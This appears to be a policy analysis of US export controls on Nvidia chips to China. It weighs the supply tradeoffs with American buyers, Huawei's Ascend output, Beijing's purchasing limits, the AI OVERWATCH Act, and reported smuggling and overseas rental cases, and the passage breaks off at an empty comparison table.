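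Nvidia denies there is a tradeoff. In December 2025 it told Reuters that licensed H200 sales to China would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States". It had made a similar claim about the H20 in September. That claim is easy to believe because H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to VectorShift, or 0.1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue.

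The claim about the H200 is harder to accept. Reuters reported that Nvidia told Chinese clients it planned to add production capacity for the chip and would take orders for it from the second quarter of 2026. New capacity would protect American orders that Nvidia had already scheduled. But in August 2026 Huang told investors that the company had secured a lot of supply and "we just need a lot more", so Nvidia could have used at least some of the new capacity for American customers. Nvidia's statement may well be true if it means that no scheduled American delivery slipped, but it is doubtful if it means that Americans could not have had more chips.

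Nvidia has a commercial reason to put newer chips first. Kress said in August that Hopper sales were lowering the company's gross margin, so Nvidia makes less gross profit on a dollar of H200 sales than on a dollar of its other sales.

### What 200,000 unbuilt H200s would yield

*China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was considering letting Chinese companies buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had asked for. Suppose Nvidia used the inputs for those chips to build Blackwell B200s instead.

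The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware. It has six 24-gigabyte stacks, with a little capacity held back, while the B200 has eight 24-gigabyte stacks. For packaging, the example uses the combined area of the processor and memory, counting each stack as 121 square millimeters.

| Input | One H200 | One B200 | B200s from 200,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon (mm²) | 814 | about 1,600 | about 102,000 |
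| Packaging area (mm²) | about 1,540 | about 2,570 | about 120,000 |
| Memory stacks | 6 | 8 | 150,000 |

Processor silicon runs out first, so the answer is about 102,000 B200s, roughly one for every two H200s. Using the TPP of each chip:

H200s not built: 200,000 × 15,832 = 3.2 billion

B200s built instead: 102,000 × 36,000 = 3.7 billion

American buyers would gain about 16% more computing power than Chinese buyers lost. About 390,000 memory stacks would be left over.

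The result changes if Nvidia has spare wafers and packaging and is short only of memory, because the freed memory would then allow 150,000 more B200s. That assumption could be closer to the truth in late 2026, since Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected prices to rise further. But the advantage disappears with the B300, whose eight stacks each contain 12 memory dies instead of 8. A B300 needs 96 dies and an H200 needs 48, so the freed memory would be enough for only 100,000 B300s, even if the memory makers could restack the dies.

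The example assumes that both chips have the same share of defects, that TSMC can switch wafers between them, and that Nvidia can get every other part. The packaging assumption is the weakest, because Blackwell uses a newer version of CoWoS than the H200 and TSMC might have to convert equipment first. The wafers and memory would be of little direct use for Rubin, so they will become less valuable to American buyers as Nvidia phases out Blackwell.

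Amazon's cloud unit agreed in August 2026 to deploy 2 million more Nvidia chips over eight quarters, or about 250,000 a quarter. The freed inputs, enough for 102,000 chips, would cover roughly five weeks of deliveries to Amazon alone.

The first H200 shipments to China were smaller still. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), although James reported that American licenses allowed each company up to 100,000. Those first 20,000 chips used enough silicon for about 10,000 B200s. If all 879,000 chips that BIS approved were H200s and Nvidia built every one, they would use enough silicon for about 447,000 B200s. Supporters of the priority bills can fairly call that a serious loss during a shortage, but it would happen only if Beijing let the chips in or Chinese companies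 installed them abroad.

### Would blocking the sales shorten the wait?

Nvidia's forecast of a shortage already excludes sales to China. Kress said in August that the company's outlook included no revenue from data-center computing chips in China, and the forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 also excludes it, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Customers would face a shortage through January 2028 even if Nvidia sold nothing to China, so a ban could keep the shortage from getting worse but could not end it.

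At their recent pace, sales to China would make the shortage only a little worse. Nvidia's sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, about 2% of its data-center revenue. At that rate, they would total $9.6 billion a year. Nvidia's total revenue for fiscal 2027 is on course to exceed $400 billion, so growth of 75% would bring it to about $700 billion in fiscal 2028. If revenue is a fair guide to the inputs used, moving $9.6 billion of production from China to other customers would raise their supply by about 1.4%. A buyer at the end of a 12-month queue would get its chips about five days earlier.

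Raising the growth forecast from 70% to 75% added about $20 billion to expected revenue, twice as much as a year of sales to China at that pace. Some of that may reflect higher prices, but Kress also credited better supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Nvidia made these commitments while expecting no such sales in China, which weakens the argument that Chinese orders are needed to pay for new factories and packaging lines. But if TSMC or a memory maker were adding capacity for Chinese orders, a ban could lead it to cancel the expansion, and American buyers would get no extra chips.

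American buyers might not get the freed chips either. According to 东方财富网, Nvidia said in November that it charges customers uniform prices and allocates supply mainly by whether they have sites and funding ready, so the next chips might go to Microsoft or to a well-funded cloud company in the Gulf. The startups that Warren wanted to protect would benefit mainly by renting the chips from whichever company bought them.

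Some American buyers also lack the electricity to run more chips. Brookings cites Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who said in October 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power" but that it might later move to chips. It also cites Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said that month that her company had been "short the space or the power" rather than processors. Nvidia's 2026 forecasts suggest that the bottleneck has since moved at least partly to chips. Power still matters, because 102,000 B200s would need about 100 megawatts for the chips alone, and a buyer without that much spare power could not run them all.

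A ban would help American buyers fastest if it applied to finished chips. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are already made, so blocking their delivery wouldn't free any wafers or memory. But Nvidia could sell any it still owned to American companies, and high rental prices for Hopper chips suggest it would find buyers. A right of first refusal would therefore help American buyers more now than it would have with the H20 in 2025.

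### Who has the data

Nvidia's order book would answer most of these questions if it showed the requested, promised and actual delivery dates for each customer. Server makers such as Dell and Foxconn also have some of this information, because many buyers order from them instead of Nvidia. TSMC knows how many wafers and how much packaging capacity went to each product, and the memory makers know which memory stacks could have gone into another chip. Only the cloud companies know how many of their chips are idle for lack of power.

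BIS should already have some of this information from exporters' H200 applications, which the committees with jurisdiction can demand. The committees could also ask for delivery dates for American buyers in the months after Nvidia halted H200 production and after it restarted, allowing for the several months it takes to turn a wafer into a working server. If Blackwell deliveries sped up after the halt and slowed after the restart, and no other change in supply explained it, that would be much better evidence of a tradeoff than anything either side has published.

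## Do chip sales keep China dependent or strengthen its AI?

Even if selling chips to China barely delays American orders, it could still change how the two countries compare in AI. Opponents of statutory limits argue that sales keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software and deprive Huawei of customers. Supporters of limits reply that China will build its own chips regardless, so sales only add to its computing power. Until about 2028, the evidence favors the supporters, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for the customers it already has. After that, losing customers could hurt Huawei more, so the opponents' argument is harder to dismiss.

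### How many chips China can make

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. The research group Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by adding up the memory it could obtain, since high-bandwidth memory is the part that China most lacks. The median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025:

- 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory that Chinese factories make in large numbers
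- 430,000 with memory from an old Samsung stockpile or from smuggling in 2025
- 240,000 with high-bandwidth memory from two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC
- 80,000 with memory from smuggling in 2026

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate because they rest on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative.

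Other estimates use different evidence. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, looked at supplies of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* (2025) relied on people familiar with Huawei's plans. For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reported a company target, while 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reported a lower JP Morgan forecast based on factory output.

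| Estimate | Basis | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Epoch AI) | Memory supply | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei (SemiAnalysis) | Die supply | 507,000 | 805,000 | – |
| Huawei's plan (KrASIA) | People familiar with it | – | – | Up to 1.6 million dies |
| Cambricon's target (Tom's Hardware) | Company | – | – | 500,000 |
| Cambricon (JP Morgan) | Factory output | – | 25,000–30,000 | 300,000–350,000 |

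Huawei's planned 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate, because its main chips contain two dies each. But the plan dates from September 2025, and Epoch AI's higher figure matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

Factories are a less serious bottleneck than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend production would need at most 20,000 a month. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Even if Huawei had the memory, it would therefore take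 most of a year for a surge in orders to increase deliveries.

### How far behind Huawei is

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. For most chips, it divides the chip's 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same speed, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

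Huawei's best chip for 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 series, and the gap should grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. The first Ascend chip that might come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, is due in late 2028.

Huawei's Ascend chips compare better on memory bandwidth. The 950DT can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 4,800 for the H200. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times the computing power per dollar. Ascend chips are therefore a more plausible substitute for running finished models than for training new ones.

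Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, and the 5.9 million chips Nvidia should ship in 2026 equal 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the estimate's confidence intervals. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's less mature software gets less out of the hardware.

The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output could also grow. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it might make 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

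National shares of AI computing power are harder to estimate than company output. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The ownership figure is based on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of purchases, and for China it covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Because it excludes Cambricon's chips and probably most smuggled ones, 10% is likely the better estimate of the share physically in China.

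Both figures might be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the group's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because China discloses little about them. But the known sites are small by American standards. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American one.

### What different sales volumes would do

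BIS approved 879,000 chips for China in six months. If all were H200s, they would match Huawei's entire 2026 output in H100-equivalents, since each H200 counts as one. The table below adds different volumes of H200 sales to Huawei's output. It assumes that Nvidia takes the chips from its existing production of 23 million H100-equivalents, and that Huawei makes and sells the same number of chips regardless of Nvidia's sales.

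| H200s sold to China in a year | New computing power for China (H100-equivalents) | China's share of Nvidia and Huawei output | Rest of the world's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 million | 3.7% | 26 to 1 |
| 200,000 (roughly the limit Beijing considered) | 1.08 million | 4.5% | 21 to 1 |
| 879,000 (BIS approvals) | 1.76 million | 7.4% | 13 to 1 |
| 3.4 million (companies' requests) | 4.28 million | 18% | 5 to 1 |

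These shares leave out other chipmakers, including Google and Cambricon, as well as chips that China rents or smuggles, but they still show why sales volume matters so much to the argument. Selling 200,000 chips would add about a quarter to what Huawei supplies, and the rest of the world would keep an enormous lead. If 3.4 million were sold, Chinese companies would get nearly five times as much new computing power as from Huawei alone.

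The assumption about Huawei is the one that opponents of limits would dispute. If H200s replaced Ascend chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, China would gain less:

Net gain = computing power sold − Huawei computing power displaced

In 2026, American chip sales to China probably displace almost no Huawei sales. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made this point about the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. Huawei cannot meet demand at home or abroad, so it could lose some customers and still sell all its chips. The think tank also expected Beijing to create demand for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

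H200 sales could displace Huawei's production later if Huawei or its suppliers responded to lost orders by building fewer factories. But to cancel out 879,000 H200s by the end of 2028, the lost orders would have to reduce Huawei's production by 879,000 H100-equivalents, almost everything it is likely to make from Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2028. A reduction that large seems implausible while the Chinese government wants the factories built and other Chinese chip designers are competing for the same memory.

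### What Beijing lets companies buy

The Chinese government influences how many American chips Chinese companies buy. When BIS reopened H20 sales in August 2025, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia sold very few H20s that fall. Beijing's discouragement was probably the main reason, since the chip was legal to export and technically useful.

Beijing was more selective about the H200. In July 2026, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, according to reporting by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

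That division of labor weakens the argument that chip sales keep China dependent. Beijing was reserving work for Chinese suppliers where their chips perform reasonably well, and importing American chips for the rest. Under such a policy, H200 sales relieve China's worst shortage while taking few customers from Huawei. The sales do preserve some dependence, because the engineers who train Chinese models keep using Nvidia's software, but Beijing can end that arrangement when Huawei's training chips improve.

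Beijing's caution also limits the harm that supporters of a ban fear. By November, several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each. If Beijing keeps volumes this low, an American ban would change little. But a president could not count on that restraint to last. Open sales let Beijing buy heavily when it is short of chips and stop once Huawei can supply them.

Beijing publicly objects to American limits while enforcing its own. When senators tried to add three export bills to the defense bill in July 2026, a Chinese embassy spokesman told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). These positions can be consistent, since a government may want the option to buy chips without wanting many of them now. The statement is weak evidence that China values H200s,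 because one of the three bills, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment, which matters more to Huawei's future than any sale of finished chips.

### What Chinese companies want, and what Nvidia earns

Chinese companies would buy far more from Nvidia if they were free to. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000), about three times its price a year earlier. That figure comes from one unnamed person, and rents for Nvidia chips were also rising outside China. Still, buyers would be unlikely to pay this much if Ascend chips were a close substitute.

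The clearest sign of demand is orders for a much weaker product, the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia can sell in China under current rules. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million of these cards. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. Epoch AI compares Huawei's highest-volume chip, the Ascend 950PR, to another Nvidia workstation card, the RTX Pro 6000. Chinese companies therefore seem to want Nvidia hardware even where Huawei sells a chip with similar specifications.

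Opponents of limits can fairly cite those orders as proof that the dependence is real. But that dependence has so far done little harm to Huawei, which nearly doubled its output in the same year. The orders may also be inflated, as orders often are during a shortage. Nvidia told partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested, and a later Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, gave an even lower figure. If so, Nvidia's production would be the main limit on these sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act might not affect these sales, since it excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

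Nvidia currently earns little in China. It sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there in the quarter ending in October 2026, about 2% of its data-center revenue. It has since stopped shipping them, and according to AsiaOne, Kress did not say whether the halt was permanent. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects about $130 billion in total revenue in the next quarter even without those sales. If Nvidia sold 5% to 10% of 6 million workstation cards in China at about $11,400 each, it would bring in $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion, so it might soon earn more there from these cards than it ever did from the H200.

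American restrictions caused most of Nvidia's initial loss of share in China's AI data-center market, beginning in 2022. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has said they cut its share from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. But since August 2025 Washington has twice reopened part of the market, and both times Beijing kept it mostly closed. To regain its share, Nvidia would need Beijing's cooperation as well as Washington's permission.

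### What happened to Huawei with sales open and closed

If American chip sales took customers from Huawei, its business should have grown slowly while the H20 was freely available and faster once it was not. In 2024, when Nvidia could sell the H20 in China all year, Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips. In 2025, when first Washington and then Beijing obstructed H20 sales, Huawei's output rose by about 59%. In 2026, with few Nvidia data-center chips entering China legally, it was on course to rise by about another 86%.

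The timing fits the opponents' theory, but Huawei's supply of components explains the numbers at least as well. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, along with the foreign memory, and used these stocks for production in 2024 and 2025. Its output then depended on what it could obtain. Deliveries are therefore a poor measure of demand, and Huawei does not publish its order book.

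Nvidia's absence is more likely to raise Huawei's revenue than its chip output, because a company that cannot make more chips can still charge more for each one when its main competitor is gone. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in the year that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero. Some of that money would probably have gone to Nvidia in an open market, and Huawei can spend it on new designs. However, Huawei already spent about $25 billion on research across the whole company in 2024 and has government support, so it is unlikely to be short of money for its most important chips.

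The opponents' best evidence concerns software. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Nvidia improved its own software partly because demanding customers kept finding faults in it. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, since a chip shortage gives them a reason to get the most out of the chips they have, and export controls push more of their work onto Ascend. Huawei has also given the Ascend 950 hardware support for the way CUDA programs run, which should make switching easier.

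Chip sales could slow the improvement of CANN, Huawei's AI software, even when they take no revenue from Huawei. An engineer who has enough H200s has little reason to spend months fixing CANN. The effect would be strongest in training, where Beijing allows imports. In inference, Beijing's preference for Chinese chips already gives Huawei plenty of customers to learn from. Nobody has measured how much the effect matters.

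Lost customers will probably matter more toward the end of the decade. In 2026 Nvidia had access to about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply to Huawei. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, when weak chips start to hold Huawei back more than scarce memory does. With spare capacity and weak chips, Huawei would need buyers in a way it does not now. Both versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act's lock could expire in 2028, so BIS might be able to reconsider the limits at about the time the opponents' argument becomes stronger.

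### What the intelligence assessment would have to show

The AI OVERWATCH Act would put this dispute to the director of national intelligence. As part of the strategy that ends the freeze on licenses, the U.S. Congress text of H.R. 6875 requires the director to assess China's chip production for fiscal year 2026 and to provide:

1. A determination of whether access to American chips would lead the Chinese Communist Party to "cease or reduce" its work on Chinese ones.
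2. A comparison of Chinese chip production with that of the United States and its allies.
3. A quantitative analysis of how capable the AI of countries of concern would be if they relied only on their own chips, made with their own equipment and components.

The comparison is easy, since private researchers have already published one. The determination is much harder, partly because the bill does not specify how many American chips Chinese companies would have, or which ones. Access to 200,000 H200s might change nothing, while unlimited access to Blackwell chips might persuade some officials to delay an expensive factory. A useful answer would cover several quantities and generations of chips. It would also separate the party's actions from those of companies, because Alibaba could buy fewer Ascend chips while the government kept paying for new factories.

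The claim that chip sales keep China dependent would require evidence that Beijing had cut subsidies, delayed factories or relaxed its purchasing rules when American chips were available, or private evidence that it planned to. The public record suggests the opposite, since Beijing discouraged or rationed purchases when Washington allowed H20 and H200 sales. Intelligence agencies may know of internal debates that would change this conclusion, especially if the chip shortage has alarmed Chinese leaders.

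The required analysis of self-reliance unrealistically limits China to its own equipment. SMIC makes its advanced chips with foreign machines it already owns, and an American ban on chip sales would not remove them. Without foreign machines, China would make far fewer advanced chips, so the analysis could greatly exaggerate how much American chips add. Congress could fix this by also asking for a case in which China keeps its existing machines, its stockpiles, and the chips it rents or smuggles.

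The three items also omit software. None covers how many Chinese developers would move from CUDA to CANN under a ban, or how fast, although the risk of that switch is the strongest part of the case for sales. The separate technical assessment for each license comes closer, because it must cover America's global market share in AI models, cloud services and chips. But officials would assess one sale at a time, and a single sale rarely has much effect on a market.

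BIS could resume licensing soon after Congress received the strategy, regardless of whether the director found that sales weaken China's chip program or have no effect on it. The assessment would mainly strengthen or weaken each side's arguments for the next vote.

Some public evidence would help before then. The case for sales would be stronger if Huawei had unsold stock or cut its prices, or if CXMT postponed a memory factory, while Nvidia chips were entering China freely. The case would be weaker if Beijing kept its quotas after Washington had dropped all limits, because that would confirm that Beijing will not let its companies become dependent on US chips.

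The case for a ban would be weaker if Huawei's output rose well above 6% of Nvidia's soon after the ban began and Huawei attributed the growth to customers who had lost access to American chips. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips would be harder to interpret. It would show that the ban had sped up the move away from Nvidia if the developer switched because it could not buy H200s, but that sales had failed to prevent the move if H200s were easy to get at the time.

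The halt in H200 shipments since November 2026 is a partial test. Ascend deliveries in the first half of 2027 will show little of its effect, because Huawei started making most of those chips before the halt and still lacks memory. Prices, waiting times for Ascend chips and the amount of outside work on CANN should change sooner.

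## How much computing power reaches China around the controls?

Chinese developers have sources of computing power besides Huawei and licensed Nvidia chips. Some buy smuggled chips. Others rent chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which was generally legal until BIS's rule of November 2026. Some Chinese companies also lawfully own chips or buildings abroad. Smuggled chips probably made up about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, but the share could plausibly have been anywhere from a fifth to more than half. There seems to be no public estimate of how much Chinese companies rent.

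### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate, that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China around the controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of those arrived in 2025, which is more than half of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

Juniewicz estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. One method starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say left lawful supply chains. By the end of 2025, these allegations covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases made up nearly 90% of these: 141,000 in servers made by the American company Supermicro, and 111,000 apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centers.

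A rough version of the calculation shows where the wide range comes from. Juniewicz assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. The midpoints, plus 30,000 from smaller cases, come to about 191,000. Taking off a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect:

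If they detect 80%: 153,000 / 0.80 = 191,000

If they detect 25%: 153,000 / 0.25 = 612,000

If they detect 10%: 153,000 / 0.10 = 1.53 million

The full simulation gave a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. So most of the uncertainty comes from a guess about the detection rate. Juniewicz's central guess of 25% draws on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether investigators catch chip smugglers as often. The estimate also depends a good deal on Megaspeed, because the middle figure above would fall from 612,000 to about 435,000 if all its missing chips had an innocent explanation.

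The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It gave a median of 700,000 and an even wider range. The evidence includes 132 listings for controlled chips that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

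Two earlier estimates roughly agree with Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

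Customs records are a better check, since they don't depend on a guess about detection. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but an exporter has good reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 90,000 if smugglers charged double. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but the Malaysian route alone could account for a large part of the low estimate.

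### What prosecutors have charged

American prosecutions since late 2025 range from a few hundred chips to billions of dollars' worth.

| Case | Quantity or value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida shell company (November 2025) | 400 A100s shipped; two more shipments stopped | Four people arrested |
| Texas ring (December 2025) | At least $160 million exported or attempted | A plea deal indicates that about 1,800 chips reached China |
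| Thai front companies (2026) | 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips | Three people charged; the order fell through |
| Supermicro servers (March 2026, expanded in December) | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted in about three weeks | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, two fugitives |

In the Florida case, the chips went through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fortune (2025). AllMind reports that the buyers paid more than $3.8 million, and that the stopped shipments held ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. The Wire China notes that many of the chips smuggled in the Texas case were H200s, and that prosecutors announced the case on the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales. The Thai case began with a tip from Nvidia and Supermicro, according to The Daily Signal.

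The Supermicro case is more than ten times as large as any of the others. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how prosecutors think the scheme worked. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and a colleague in Taiwan directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. The Southeast Asian company then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

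The $2.5 billion covers everything that company bought in 2024 and 2025. The firmest figure for diversion is the $510 million worth that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price in the case, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, more than ByteDance and Tencent together had legally received in H200s by mid-August 2026.

To hide the missing machines, the conspirators allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. They later reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, after moving serial-number stickers with a hair dryer. These remain allegations against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Supermicro says that it is cooperating and that the defendants broke its policies.

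### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed's purchases are fairly well documented. Juniewicz quotes reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit.

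Politicians have also confused diverting chips to China with renting them remotely to customers there. Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed for diversion, citing an October 2025 report in The New York Times. According to Cherney's summary of that report, the chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia and appeared to serve customers in China remotely. If so, the chips had not reached China, and renting them out was probably legal at the time.

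Evidence of physical diversion grew stronger in late 2026. Bloomberg (2026) reported on November 28 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. That link doesn't prove that the chips were among those Megaspeed had ordered.

On December 8, the Department of Justice announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, in the Supermicro case (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China, including to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

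Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and told him in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At the usual eight chips per server, the order would contain at least 8,000 chips.

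The indictment does not charge Megaspeed, and it does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether it diverted chips. The 1,000 servers may not have come from the same stock as the 50,000 missing chips, because the Japanese company would have been the buyer on paper. Even if they did, they would account for only a small part of the missing chips.

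### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Renting is much easier to document than smuggling because companies had no reason to hide it. The New York Times examined 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand and found that at least 29 belonged to companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers (summarized in Faisal 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital helped establish, opened a site in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022. Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer and financial backer.

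A count of buildings is a poor measure of computing power, since one site may hold 1,000 chips and another 100,000. BIS gave no figure for the computing power involved when it announced its rule on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot know how China uses this computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

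The 86,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia found would equal 86,000 H100s if they were all from the H100's generation, or about 190,000 if they were mostly Blackwell chips, like the missing ones. This single provider would therefore have computing power equal to 10% to 22% of Huawei's expected output in 2026, although not all of its capacity necessarily went to Chinese customers.

Chinese companies' behavior also suggests that they rent a great deal of computing power abroad. In November 2026 they hurried to reserve foreign capacity before Washington could restrict it, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had by then set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. The quota would make little sense unless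 Chinese customers were taking around half the capacity or more at some partners. After BIS issued its rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule would slow Chinese companies' next models.

### Chips that Chinese companies own abroad

Lawful ownership is harder to separate from renting, and the Times count combines them. A Chinese company may own a data center building whose chips belong to a Malaysian company, or hold a minority stake in a foreign cloud company. A minority stake would not normally trigger BIS's headquarters test or the similar one in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

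Chinese companies can also own chips abroad under American licenses, and most of their approved H200s ended up there because of Beijing's import limits. The AI OVERWATCH Act's review would apply to those sales. Any Blackwell purchases that Chinese subsidiaries made without a license were probably unlawful, even if the chips never entered China.

### What each measure would have caught

The table compares the Supermicro case with ByteDance's use of the Malaysian site, as if each measure had been in force at the time.

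| Step | Location check | Whistleblower reward | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
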